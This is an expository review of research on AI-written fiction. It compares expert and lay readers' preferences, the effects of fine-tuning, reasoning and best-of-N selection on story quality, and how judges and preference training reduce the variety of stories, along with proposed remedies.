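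Expert and lay readers sometimes liked the same text for different reasons. In a pair of passages imitating Marilynne Robinson, an expert and a lay reader both chose the fine-tuned model's passage about longing. The lay reader called a sentence about the taste of a wild berry beautiful. The expert cited a series of parallel clauses about the wind, the sun and the moths, and the rhythm they create.

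### Training data and extra computation

No reader compared a fine-tuned text with a prompted one, but readers compared both kinds with texts by the same group of writers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses for its ratings, the results imply that experts would choose the fine-tuned text about 79% of the time and lay readers about 63%.

These effects are large compared with those of thinking. GPT-5's share of the vote rose by only 2.9 points when it reasoned at high effort, and the gaps between Arena's high-effort and plain versions of two Claude models correspond to win rates of 51% or 52%. Selection had an effect closer in size to that of changing the training data. In the nine-writer study, the best of twenty edits won 71% of its comparisons with the other two versions. Changing the training data raised expert readers' preference for the text more than any tested use of extra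 computation, but its lead over selection is fairly small and comes from comparing different experiments.

The estimates for fine-tuning also mix several models and authors. The prompted texts came from three models imitating 50 authors, and the fine-tuned texts came from GPT-4o imitating 30. With prompting alone, GPT-4o won 12% of the experts' majority verdicts, less than the three-model average, so its improvement was probably larger than the 79% figure suggests. Its improvement among lay readers was probably smaller than their estimate suggests, because GPT-4o was already their favourite of the three. In the smaller group of 131 lay readers, fine-tuning made no significant difference to its results.

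The task favoured fine-tuning because each model trained on the author it had to imitate. More thinking could not supply information about Ishiguro's prose that was missing from the model and the prompt. The library-book story has no target author, so a user would first have to decide whose books to train on. The prompts also supplied the content of every passage, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent a plot, which is where extra planning might help most.

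Fine-tuning also uses computation, with training taking on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompts contained. However, gains were no larger for authors with more text to train on, and the median cost of training and generating 100,000 words was only $81 per author. This suggests that the choice of books mattered more than the amount of training. The evidence mostly reflects lay taste, because the analysis by author pools all readers, and 21 of the 24 people who judged each fine-tuned pair on each question were lay readers.

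The researchers could easily have added a direct comparison by giving the same prompts to a reasoning model, or by having GPT-4o write twenty versions and a reward model choose one. Experts might have rated these texts nearly as highly as those produced with fine-tuning, or no higher than a single prompted draft. Either result would be better evidence of the relative value of training and extra computation than comparisons across separate studies.

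### Readers who are told who wrote the story

*Bot or not*, a much larger study of lay readers, varied what people believed about a story's author. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published it in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. They recruited readers online and told some that a person had written their story and others that ChatGPT had. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and some of the labels were false.

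According to Sarcone's *When AI Writes What We Want to Read*, readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Readers also rated a story more highly when they were told that a person had written it. ChatGPT stories that readers believed were by people received the highest ratings, The Star reported in *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

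This result is less general than the number of readers suggests, because the study used only three stories on each side. One weak human story could produce the whole difference, however many readers took part. The fine-tuning experiment used far more texts, so its similar result for lay readers deserves more weight. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report a similar result from a New York Times quiz, in which more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI passages.

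In two further studies for *Bot or not*, 905 adults read a story of each kind and did no better than chance at guessing which was which. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed more accurately, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. Literary training may still be useful, since describing oneself as knowledgeable is very different from completing a writing degree. A reader can also judge prose well without being able to tell who wrote it.

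Studies have repeatedly found that authorship labels affect readers' judgments. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes 16 experiments with 27,491 people in which readers rated texts lower when they believed AI had written them. Haverals and Martin found that labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points, and that readers valued the same features of a text differently depending on the supposed author.

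Labels may matter even in a blind test, because an expert who recognizes a chatbot's style effectively knows the label. Several writers in the fine-tuning experiment said in interviews that they had thought they could spot AI writing. They may have marked down the prompted texts partly because they guessed the source, and stopped doing so when fine-tuning removed the clues. But the share of experts' judgments that favoured AI rose by about 31 points, more than twice the label effect Haverals and Martin measured. Unless experts are much more prejudiced than other readers, recognition probably explains only part of the change.

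Blind preferences also don't reliably predict what people buy. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions another study by Chakrabarty, of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold worse than books by people. Sales depend on covers, marketing and an author's following as well as on prose, so the lower sales don't contradict the blind tests.

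### Two profiles of reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, propose that studies of AI fiction disagree because their readers value different features. They combined five existing datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in sentiment. They picture reader $j$ as giving story $i$ a value

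$$U_j(x_i) = \sum_f w_{jf}\,x_{if}$$

where $x_{if}$ is the amount of feature $f$ in the story and $w_{jf}$ is how much the reader cares about it. In practice they trained a more flexible model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher. They then recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions and sorted the readers into two groups by these contributions.

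The procedure did not use information about readers' training, but the groups it produced largely matched that training. The important features for most lay readers included sentence length, complex syntax, vocabulary and ease of reading. Those for most critics and professional writers included range of themes, sentence rhythm, variety of rhetorical devices and sentiment. Literature students fell into both groups.

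The table shows how often readers preferred the AI texts in four of the five datasets. The main results give no rate for the fifth, HANNA, whose readers were ten online workers.

| Dataset | Texts by people | Texts by AI | Readers | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | Film synopses by average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Confederacy | Five stories by writing students | 12 language models | 10 literature students | 23.0% |
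| Pron vs Prompt | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 6 critics | 13.1% |
| TTCW | Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

The preference for AI falls steeply as readers become more expert, but the human writing it was compared with also gets much better. Business students might also have preferred *New Yorker* stories to GPT-3.5's, and critics might have had little preference between an average person's film synopsis and a small model's. Because each group read different texts, we can't tell from these rates how much of the fall is due to the readers and how much to the writers.

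Both profiles show associations, not causes, as Marco and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose critics prefer Pron's synopses because the plots are better. Pron's texts also vary more in sentiment than GPT-4's, so a model trained on those critics' ratings would learn that variation in sentiment predicts their choices, even if the critics never noticed it. Marco and colleagues take the similar profiles in different datasets as a sign that the pattern is stable, but both expert datasets compare accomplished authors with early chatbots, and that alone could produce similar profiles.

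The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that the groups differ, because experts and lay readers judged the same pairs. The profiles still plausibly describe the difference, since they fit well with the lay readers' comments about clarity and the experts' comments about rhythm and imagery.

Poetry provided an early example of the same pattern in 2024, when Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported a study in which, as Marco and colleagues summarize it, lay readers often preferred AI texts even to those of canonical authors such as Shakespeare. The poems came from a model that is now several generations old, so AI verse could please general readers well before models reasoned at length. The study had no expert group, so it does not show how experts would have judged the poems. In another study, non-experts ranked magazine poems below beginners' poems, which fits the pattern if the magazines'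 editors are a fair stand-in for experts.

### Real faults or one taste among several

One explanation for the gap is that experts notice faults that lay readers miss. Experts also agreed with each other more than lay readers did, which supports this explanation. Fleiss' kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 for experts and 0.08 for lay readers on the quality of the prompted texts. After fine-tuning, it was 0.67 for experts and 0.12 for lay readers. Both groups judged the same pairs, so similarity between the texts can't explain why lay readers agreed so much less.

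The experts' change of mind is stronger evidence. If they had simply preferred human work, or the kind of prose that only their classmates write, fine-tuning on Ishiguro's novels should not have changed their judgment. They objected to something in the prompted texts that the fine-tuned texts mostly lacked.

Lay readers did not object to the change, either. Their preference for AI on quality rose from 57% to 70%, when it should have fallen if they wanted the opposite of what experts want. Part of that rise comes from using GPT-4o alone, which lay readers already liked, but nothing suggests that removing what experts disliked reduced lay support. Clichés and over-explanation may therefore be faults for both groups, with experts more sensitive to them.

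The other explanation is that the experts share a taste they learned from similar training. All of them lived in the United States, nearly all came from MFA programmes, and they were judging work by writers with the same training. If the programmes teach a common standard, the experts would probably agree closely whether or not that standard is right. One of the writers compared "the homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of American MFA programmes.

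Some of the disagreements also plainly reflect taste rather than a failure to notice something. The Wallace imitation used long sentences on purpose, and the lay reader who disliked them was reacting to a style that many people don't enjoy. Experts can prefer easy reading too. Another writer admitted in an interview that they had looked mainly for readability and had perhaps chosen the easier text over the more unusual one.

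Lay readers preferred AI texts produced by prompting alone to those of the trained writers. Overlooking faults such as clichés would not give readers a reason to prefer the texts containing those faults, so lay readers must also have valued something in the AI texts, perhaps clarity, that the experts valued less. The evidence suggests that lay readers miss clichés and needless explanation, but that they and experts value difficulty and unusual style differently.

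Low agreement among lay readers also means that they have no single rival taste to set against the experts'. Some may like plain prose and others ornate prose, and some may have clicked through quickly. Averaging many of them still gives a usable result. If kappa is treated as the correlation between two judges, the reliability of an average over $n$ judges is

$$\frac{n\kappa}{1 + (n-1)\kappa}$$

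On the prompted texts, this gives a consistency of about 0.68 for a panel of three experts and 0.62 for the 19 lay readers who judged each pair. One expert is about as consistent as a panel of eight lay readers, though the two groups have different preferences.

### Whose verdict on extra computation

If experts detect real faults, the case that extra computation does little for fiction is weaker than it appears. The human judges whose ratings showed small or uncertain gains mostly had no professional training. They include Arena's voters, the undergraduates who compared GPT-5's stories and the online workers who judged the best and worst of 64 drafts. The clearest gain from selection appeared in the judgments of nine trained writers, and people who work in creative writing preferred chapters written from a trained model's plans. Extended reasoning could remove clichés and still hardly change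 lay voters' choices, because those voters barely notice them.

Expertise might not explain this pattern, since the studies also used different texts and methods. No study has had trained writers compare texts by the same model with thinking on and off, so nobody knows whether they would see a difference. They might prefer the version written without thinking if long reasoning made the prose more orderly and explanatory.

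If expert judgment is instead one taste among several, any claim that extra computation does or doesn't improve writing has to specify for which readers. A method could please experts and annoy everyone else, yet show no effect when the two groups' ratings are averaged. Researchers could detect this difference by having both groups judge the same texts and reporting the results separately, as the fine-tuning experiment did.

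The choice of readers matters even more for best-of-N, because the scorer ranks every draft by somebody's taste. WQRM's choices pleased writers whose training was much like that of the writers it had learned from, but nobody asked lay readers to rank the same passages. Lay readers might well have agreed with the writers, as they did about the fine-tuned texts, but they also preferred GPT-4o's unedited style to that of trained writers. A scorer like WQRM could discard the draft that a user with that preference would have enjoyed most.

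## How reasoning and selection affect the variety of stories

A scorer that ranks every draft by the same taste can make the stories that different users receive more alike, an effect researchers call homogenization. Suppose that in 20% of a model's drafts of the library-book story, the man finds a letter from his late wife between the pages, and that the judge always ranks such a draft first. Best-of-N then returns the letter plot whenever the pool contains at least one example of it. If a share $p$ of all drafts have the plot, the probability of this is

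$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

which comes to 83% for 8 drafts and 99% for 20. Of 100 users who ask for this story, about 20 would get the letter without selection, and 99 would get it with a pool of 20. Each of them might be happy with the result, and none would notice a problem without reading the others' stories.

Few real judges have such a rigid preference. The table also includes a judge with a milder one, whose scores average one standard deviation higher for the letter plot than for other plots, and a judge that favours no plot. It shows how often the selected story has the letter plot, assuming that scores within each plot are normally distributed.

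| Drafts | Always prefers the letter | Mildly prefers the letter | Favours no plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 83% | 47% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 58% | 20% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 74% | 20% |

Selection leaves the plots as varied as before if the judge favours no plot, however strict it is about the prose. It can increase variety if the judge rewards difference. Suppose the letter plot appears in 80% of drafts and ten other plots appear in 2% each. A judge that always picks the rarest plot in a pool of twenty drafts would return the letter plot about 1% of the time and each of the others about 10% of the time. But some plots may be rare because they are bad, so this could easily lower the quality of the stories.

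### Models compared with people

Even without selection, models' stories seem to vary less than those of a group of people. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words. They used only pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the second writer was unlikely to have reacted to the first. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, then wrote two stories for each prompt.

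Annotators read three stories written for the same prompt and decided which of two was closer to the third. They compared theme, events and outcome, and ignored style, names and setting. One annotator in India and one in Nigeria judged each of 100 sets, and they agreed 86% of the time. When the third story was by a model and the other two were by a person and a different model, they picked the model's story in 91% of judgments. Even when the third story was by a person, they picked a model's story over another person's in 73% of judgments, although only 11 sets tested this.

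For a larger comparison, GPT-5 summarized each story's theme, events and outcome, and another model measured how similar the summaries were. This method matched the annotators' choices 82% of the time. When the reference story was by a large model, a second story by the same model was closer to it than the rival story was, usually in 80% to 90% of comparisons. For human stories, the figure was 31%.

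A figure below 50% means that a human story tends to be closer to a model's story than to another person's. This can happen if the models write stories near the centre of the range, because a story in the middle of a scattered group is closer to most of its members than they are to one another, even if it isn't a particularly good match for any of them. Thennal D K and Hatzel therefore describe the leading models as converging on a generic "mean" narrative.

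The comparison is slightly biased against the models, because each model wrote both of its stories while the human stories came from different people, and two stories by one person might also be alike. But this can't be the whole explanation, because stories by different models also resembled one another more than they resembled human stories. And if thousands of people ask the same model for a story, its output does replace the work of many writers.

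### The "Artificial Hivemind"

An earlier study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), found similar repetition in a wider range of requests. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, including requests for stories, slogans and explanations. For 100 of these requests, they had each of 25 models write 50 answers. They then converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and scored their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

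Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. If this holds for fiction, drawing the drafts from several models would add less variety than one might hope.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the problem. Answers to one request share a topic, vocabulary and format, so they score as fairly similar even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

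In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, most models asked for a metaphor about time answer that time is a river. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. However, people have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people would do so now. The comparison of whole stories includes human writers, so it is better evidence that models are unusually repetitive.

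Jiang and colleagues also tested how well automatic judges score answers that people disagree about. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs. The scores of reward models and AI judges followed the average human rating less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed most.

Part of this drop is unavoidable, since nearly equal answers are harder to rank. Still, the result shows that selection could do the most harm when answers have similar average ratings. If half of readers love the letter plot and half prefer a comic ending, the two plots will have similar averages, but a judge may consistently score one higher. Best-of-N would then give nearly everyone that plot, including the half who prefer the other.

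### Training before release

Models lose much of their variety during training, before a user asks for anything. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of training on summarization and instruction-following. One used example answers, and the other added a reward based on human preferences. The model trained on preferences gave considerably more similar answers to the same request.

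If 60% of annotators prefer the letter plot, a model can win the most comparisons by always writing it. Selection by a judge with a fixed taste works the same way, but training changes the model itself, so even a user who asks for a single draft gets the favoured plot.

The process can also reinforce itself. *RefMix* (2026) points out that if a good kind of answer is missing from the pool the model learns from, it receives no reward and becomes rarer in later pools. A plot found in 1% of drafts would appear in only about 8% of pools of eight drafts. Best-of-N does not create this feedback loop because it leaves the model unchanged.

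*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that preference training is not the only cause of reduced variety. The researchers followed one small model, Olmo 3, through each stage of its training. They had each version write 16 stories per prompt and calculated how many completely different stories would give the same amount of variety. The figure was 6.9 for the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and about 2.6 for both finished versions, one trained to reason and one to answer directly.

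Averaged over 15 kinds of task, the reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety while learning from example answers, which came from just two other models. The direct version learned from more varied examples and lost 38% at that stage, then another 23% during preference training. Both ended up with a little over a third of the original variety. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter as much as whether the training uses preferences.

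Some of the lost variety was probably not worth keeping. Thennal D K and Hatzel left the same base model out of their study because it did not write coherent stories. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. The finished models also used more varied wording than the base model but told more similar stories. A user comparing two drafts sentence by sentence could easily miss how much they have in common.

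### Thinking on and off

The Olmo models also give the clearest evidence on reasoning. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning version from thinking before it wrote a story, their measure of variety rose by 0.046. Training had lowered it from 0.54 to 0.20, so switching off thinking recovered only about 14% of the loss. The model had not been trained to write without thinking first, but the stories' quality fell only slightly.

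Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily reduce the variety of its stories, either. Karouzos and colleagues tested versions of the base model trained with reinforcement learning, some on mathematics or code, without first learning from example answers or preferences. Their stories were nearly as varied as the base model's, but an AI judge preferred them to the base model's only about half the time.

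Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that thinking has at most a mild effect on the variety of stories, and that the effect depends on the model. With thinking on, a second story by Qwen3 was closer to its first than a rival story was 89.8% of the time, compared with 83.5% with thinking off. Qwen3 wrote only 88 stories in each setting, so the gap could be due to chance. For OLMo 3.1, they compared separate thinking and non-thinking releases and describe the thinking one as less repetitive. But they give the figures as "93.5 vs 89.8", which would mean the thinking release was more repetitive if its figure comes first, as it does in their Qwen3 comparison.

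Results from other kinds of writing are just as mixed. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), thinking made Qwen3-8B's research proposals more repetitive. The share that sought to bridge existing lines of work rose from about 50% to 71%. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing, found no systematic relationship between reasoning training and variety.

How the model uses its thinking may explain the difference. If it lists five plots for the library-book story and always chooses the one it rates highest, the chain of thought works like best-of-N with a fixed selection criterion. If it uses the list to avoid obvious choices, thinking could widen the range instead. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models received step-by-step instructions to list 30 ideas and then make them bolder and more different. The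 number of categories covered grew about 8% faster than without the instructions, a small but statistically reliable gain.

### The effect of selection itself

Few studies directly measure how selection affects variety, and the available ones don't involve fiction. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) found that choosing the better of two answers slightly increased the variety of words across a set of requests. But two answers is a very small pool, and word variety across different requests doesn't show whether many users making the same request would get the same plot.

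*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-16 with other methods for making a small model follow instructions. The methods had similar overall scores for variety, but a measure based on meaning suggested that their answers were generally less varied than the original model's. The study tested only N = 16, so it doesn't show whether variety keeps falling as N rises.

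The effect of heavy selection on stories is therefore mostly inferred. AI judges and reward models have consistent preferences, such as GPT-4o's preference for AI prose, and the formula shows that the effect of even a mild preference grows with the size of the pool. But a preference for a certain kind of prose need not favour one plot, so a scorer like WQRM might make the sentences in everyone's stories more alike while leaving the range of plots almost unchanged.

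Researchers could run a rough test on Fein and colleagues' existing stories. They could repeatedly draw pools of 4, 8 or 16 from the 64 stories for each prompt, use a reward model to pick a winner from each pool, and measure how similar the winners are. Comparing the winners with randomly chosen stories would separate the effect of selection from the repetition already present in the 64 stories.

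Larger pools of drafts may also contain less new material than their size suggests. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reports that Moon and colleagues found that each additional AI-written essay adds less variety to a collection than the one before, and that this decline is steeper than for human essays. Similar drafts also limit the gain from selection, so a user with a repetitive model has two reasons to look for more varied drafts before generating a larger number.

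### Choosing for both quality and variety

The most direct remedy is to penalize similarity when choosing. Suppose a user wants to see five of twenty drafts. The judge picks the highest-scoring draft first and then repeatedly picks the draft with the highest value of

$$r(x, y) - \lambda \max_j \operatorname{sim}(y, y_j)$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the draft's score, the $y_j$ are the drafts already chosen, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily similarity counts. The user then sees several plots instead of five versions of the letter. The extra cost is small, because a program only has to compare drafts that already exist.

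This does not increase variety between users who each receive a single story, because the first draft chosen is still the highest-scoring one. Picking a plot at random and then returning the best draft with that plot works better for them. If the twenty drafts are spread evenly over five plots, the judge chooses among four drafts, and each plot reaches about 20% of users.

Choosing the plot at random can lower quality, depending on whether readers share the judge's preference for the letter plot. If readers like all five plots equally, almost nothing is lost compared with a judge that always picks the letter plot, because that judge also chooses among only about four drafts. If readers rate the letter plot one standard deviation above the others, choosing at random lowers quality by an average of 0.8 standard deviations.

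Choosing the plot before writing would be more efficient. The model could list several plots, a program could pick one at random, and the model could then write all twenty drafts with that plot. The judge would still have twenty drafts to choose from, and the process would take little more computation than ordinary best-of-20. This would help only if the model can list plots that differ in more than their details.

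Verbalized sampling uses a similar list. It prompts the model for several answers with an estimated probability for each, to bring out answers the model would rarely give if asked for only one. A program can then draw one answer according to those probabilities. Five 100-token outlines would add 500 tokens, half the length of the finished library-book story, while five complete stories would take 5,000. However, the stated probabilities may not match how often the model would write each plot, and they don't measure how good each plot is.

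Tests suggest that simpler prompts increase variety only to a limited extent. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the stories that a group of models had already written for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but the models' stories were still much more like one another than like human stories. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts, many based on established creativity techniques, on design problems. Simple prompting strategies made individual ideas more original, but different models still produced similar ones.

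Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with short metaphors. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers they could not classify roughly doubled. They did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

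Users can also raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. In Thennal D K and Hatzel's tests, this made a clear difference only to a version of OLMo that had not yet had preference training. Its self-similarity fell from 99% to 77% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, while versions with preference training barely changed.

Another option is to use several models and choose the best one for each request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) scored sets of answers on variety and quality combined. The best single model scored 23.8%, while a perfect choice of model for every request would have scored 33.0%. A real system would gain less, because it has to predict which model will do best.

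### Changing the model or the planner

Developers can also reward variety during training. If seven of eight good drafts have the letter plot and one has a comic ending, ordinary training rewards all eight about equally, while a diversity reward gives the comic one extra credit. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), giving such a reward more weight steadily increased the variety of role-playing answers, while their measured quality stayed largely stable.

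*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rewarded novelty in a similar way. It increased the variety of summaries by 18% for a model with 1 billion parameters and by 14% for one with 3 billion. These gains are encouraging, but it is much easier to produce varied summaries than varied stories that are also good. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) instead adjusted a model's weights after training. On creativity tests with paragraph-length answers, it reduced repetition within a model by 5.5% and similarity between models by 6.3%, which is a small improvement if most of a model's answers are alike to begin with.

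All of these methods need access to the model's weights, so people who use a commercial chatbot can't apply them. They can still supply the plot themselves, and some evidence suggests that this works. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided the writing of a story into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories people did every step, for others an AI model did, and for the rest a person did one kind of step and the AI did the others.

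Non-expert raters found the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, but the AI stories were less varied. When a person wrote only the plan, the stories were more varied than the all-AI ones and rated about as creative. When a person did the revising instead, the stories were also more varied but were rated less creative. Each arrangement had only 20 to 30 chains, so small differences between them are unreliable.

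The AI models mostly kept and elaborated what was already in a draft, while people more often removed or transformed it. Further rounds of AI revision may therefore polish a familiar plot without replacing it, but they can also leave a person's unusual plan intact. Providing such a plan takes a few minutes of someone's attention for each story, which is easy for a writer with one story in mind but impractical for a company that wants to produce thousands automatically.
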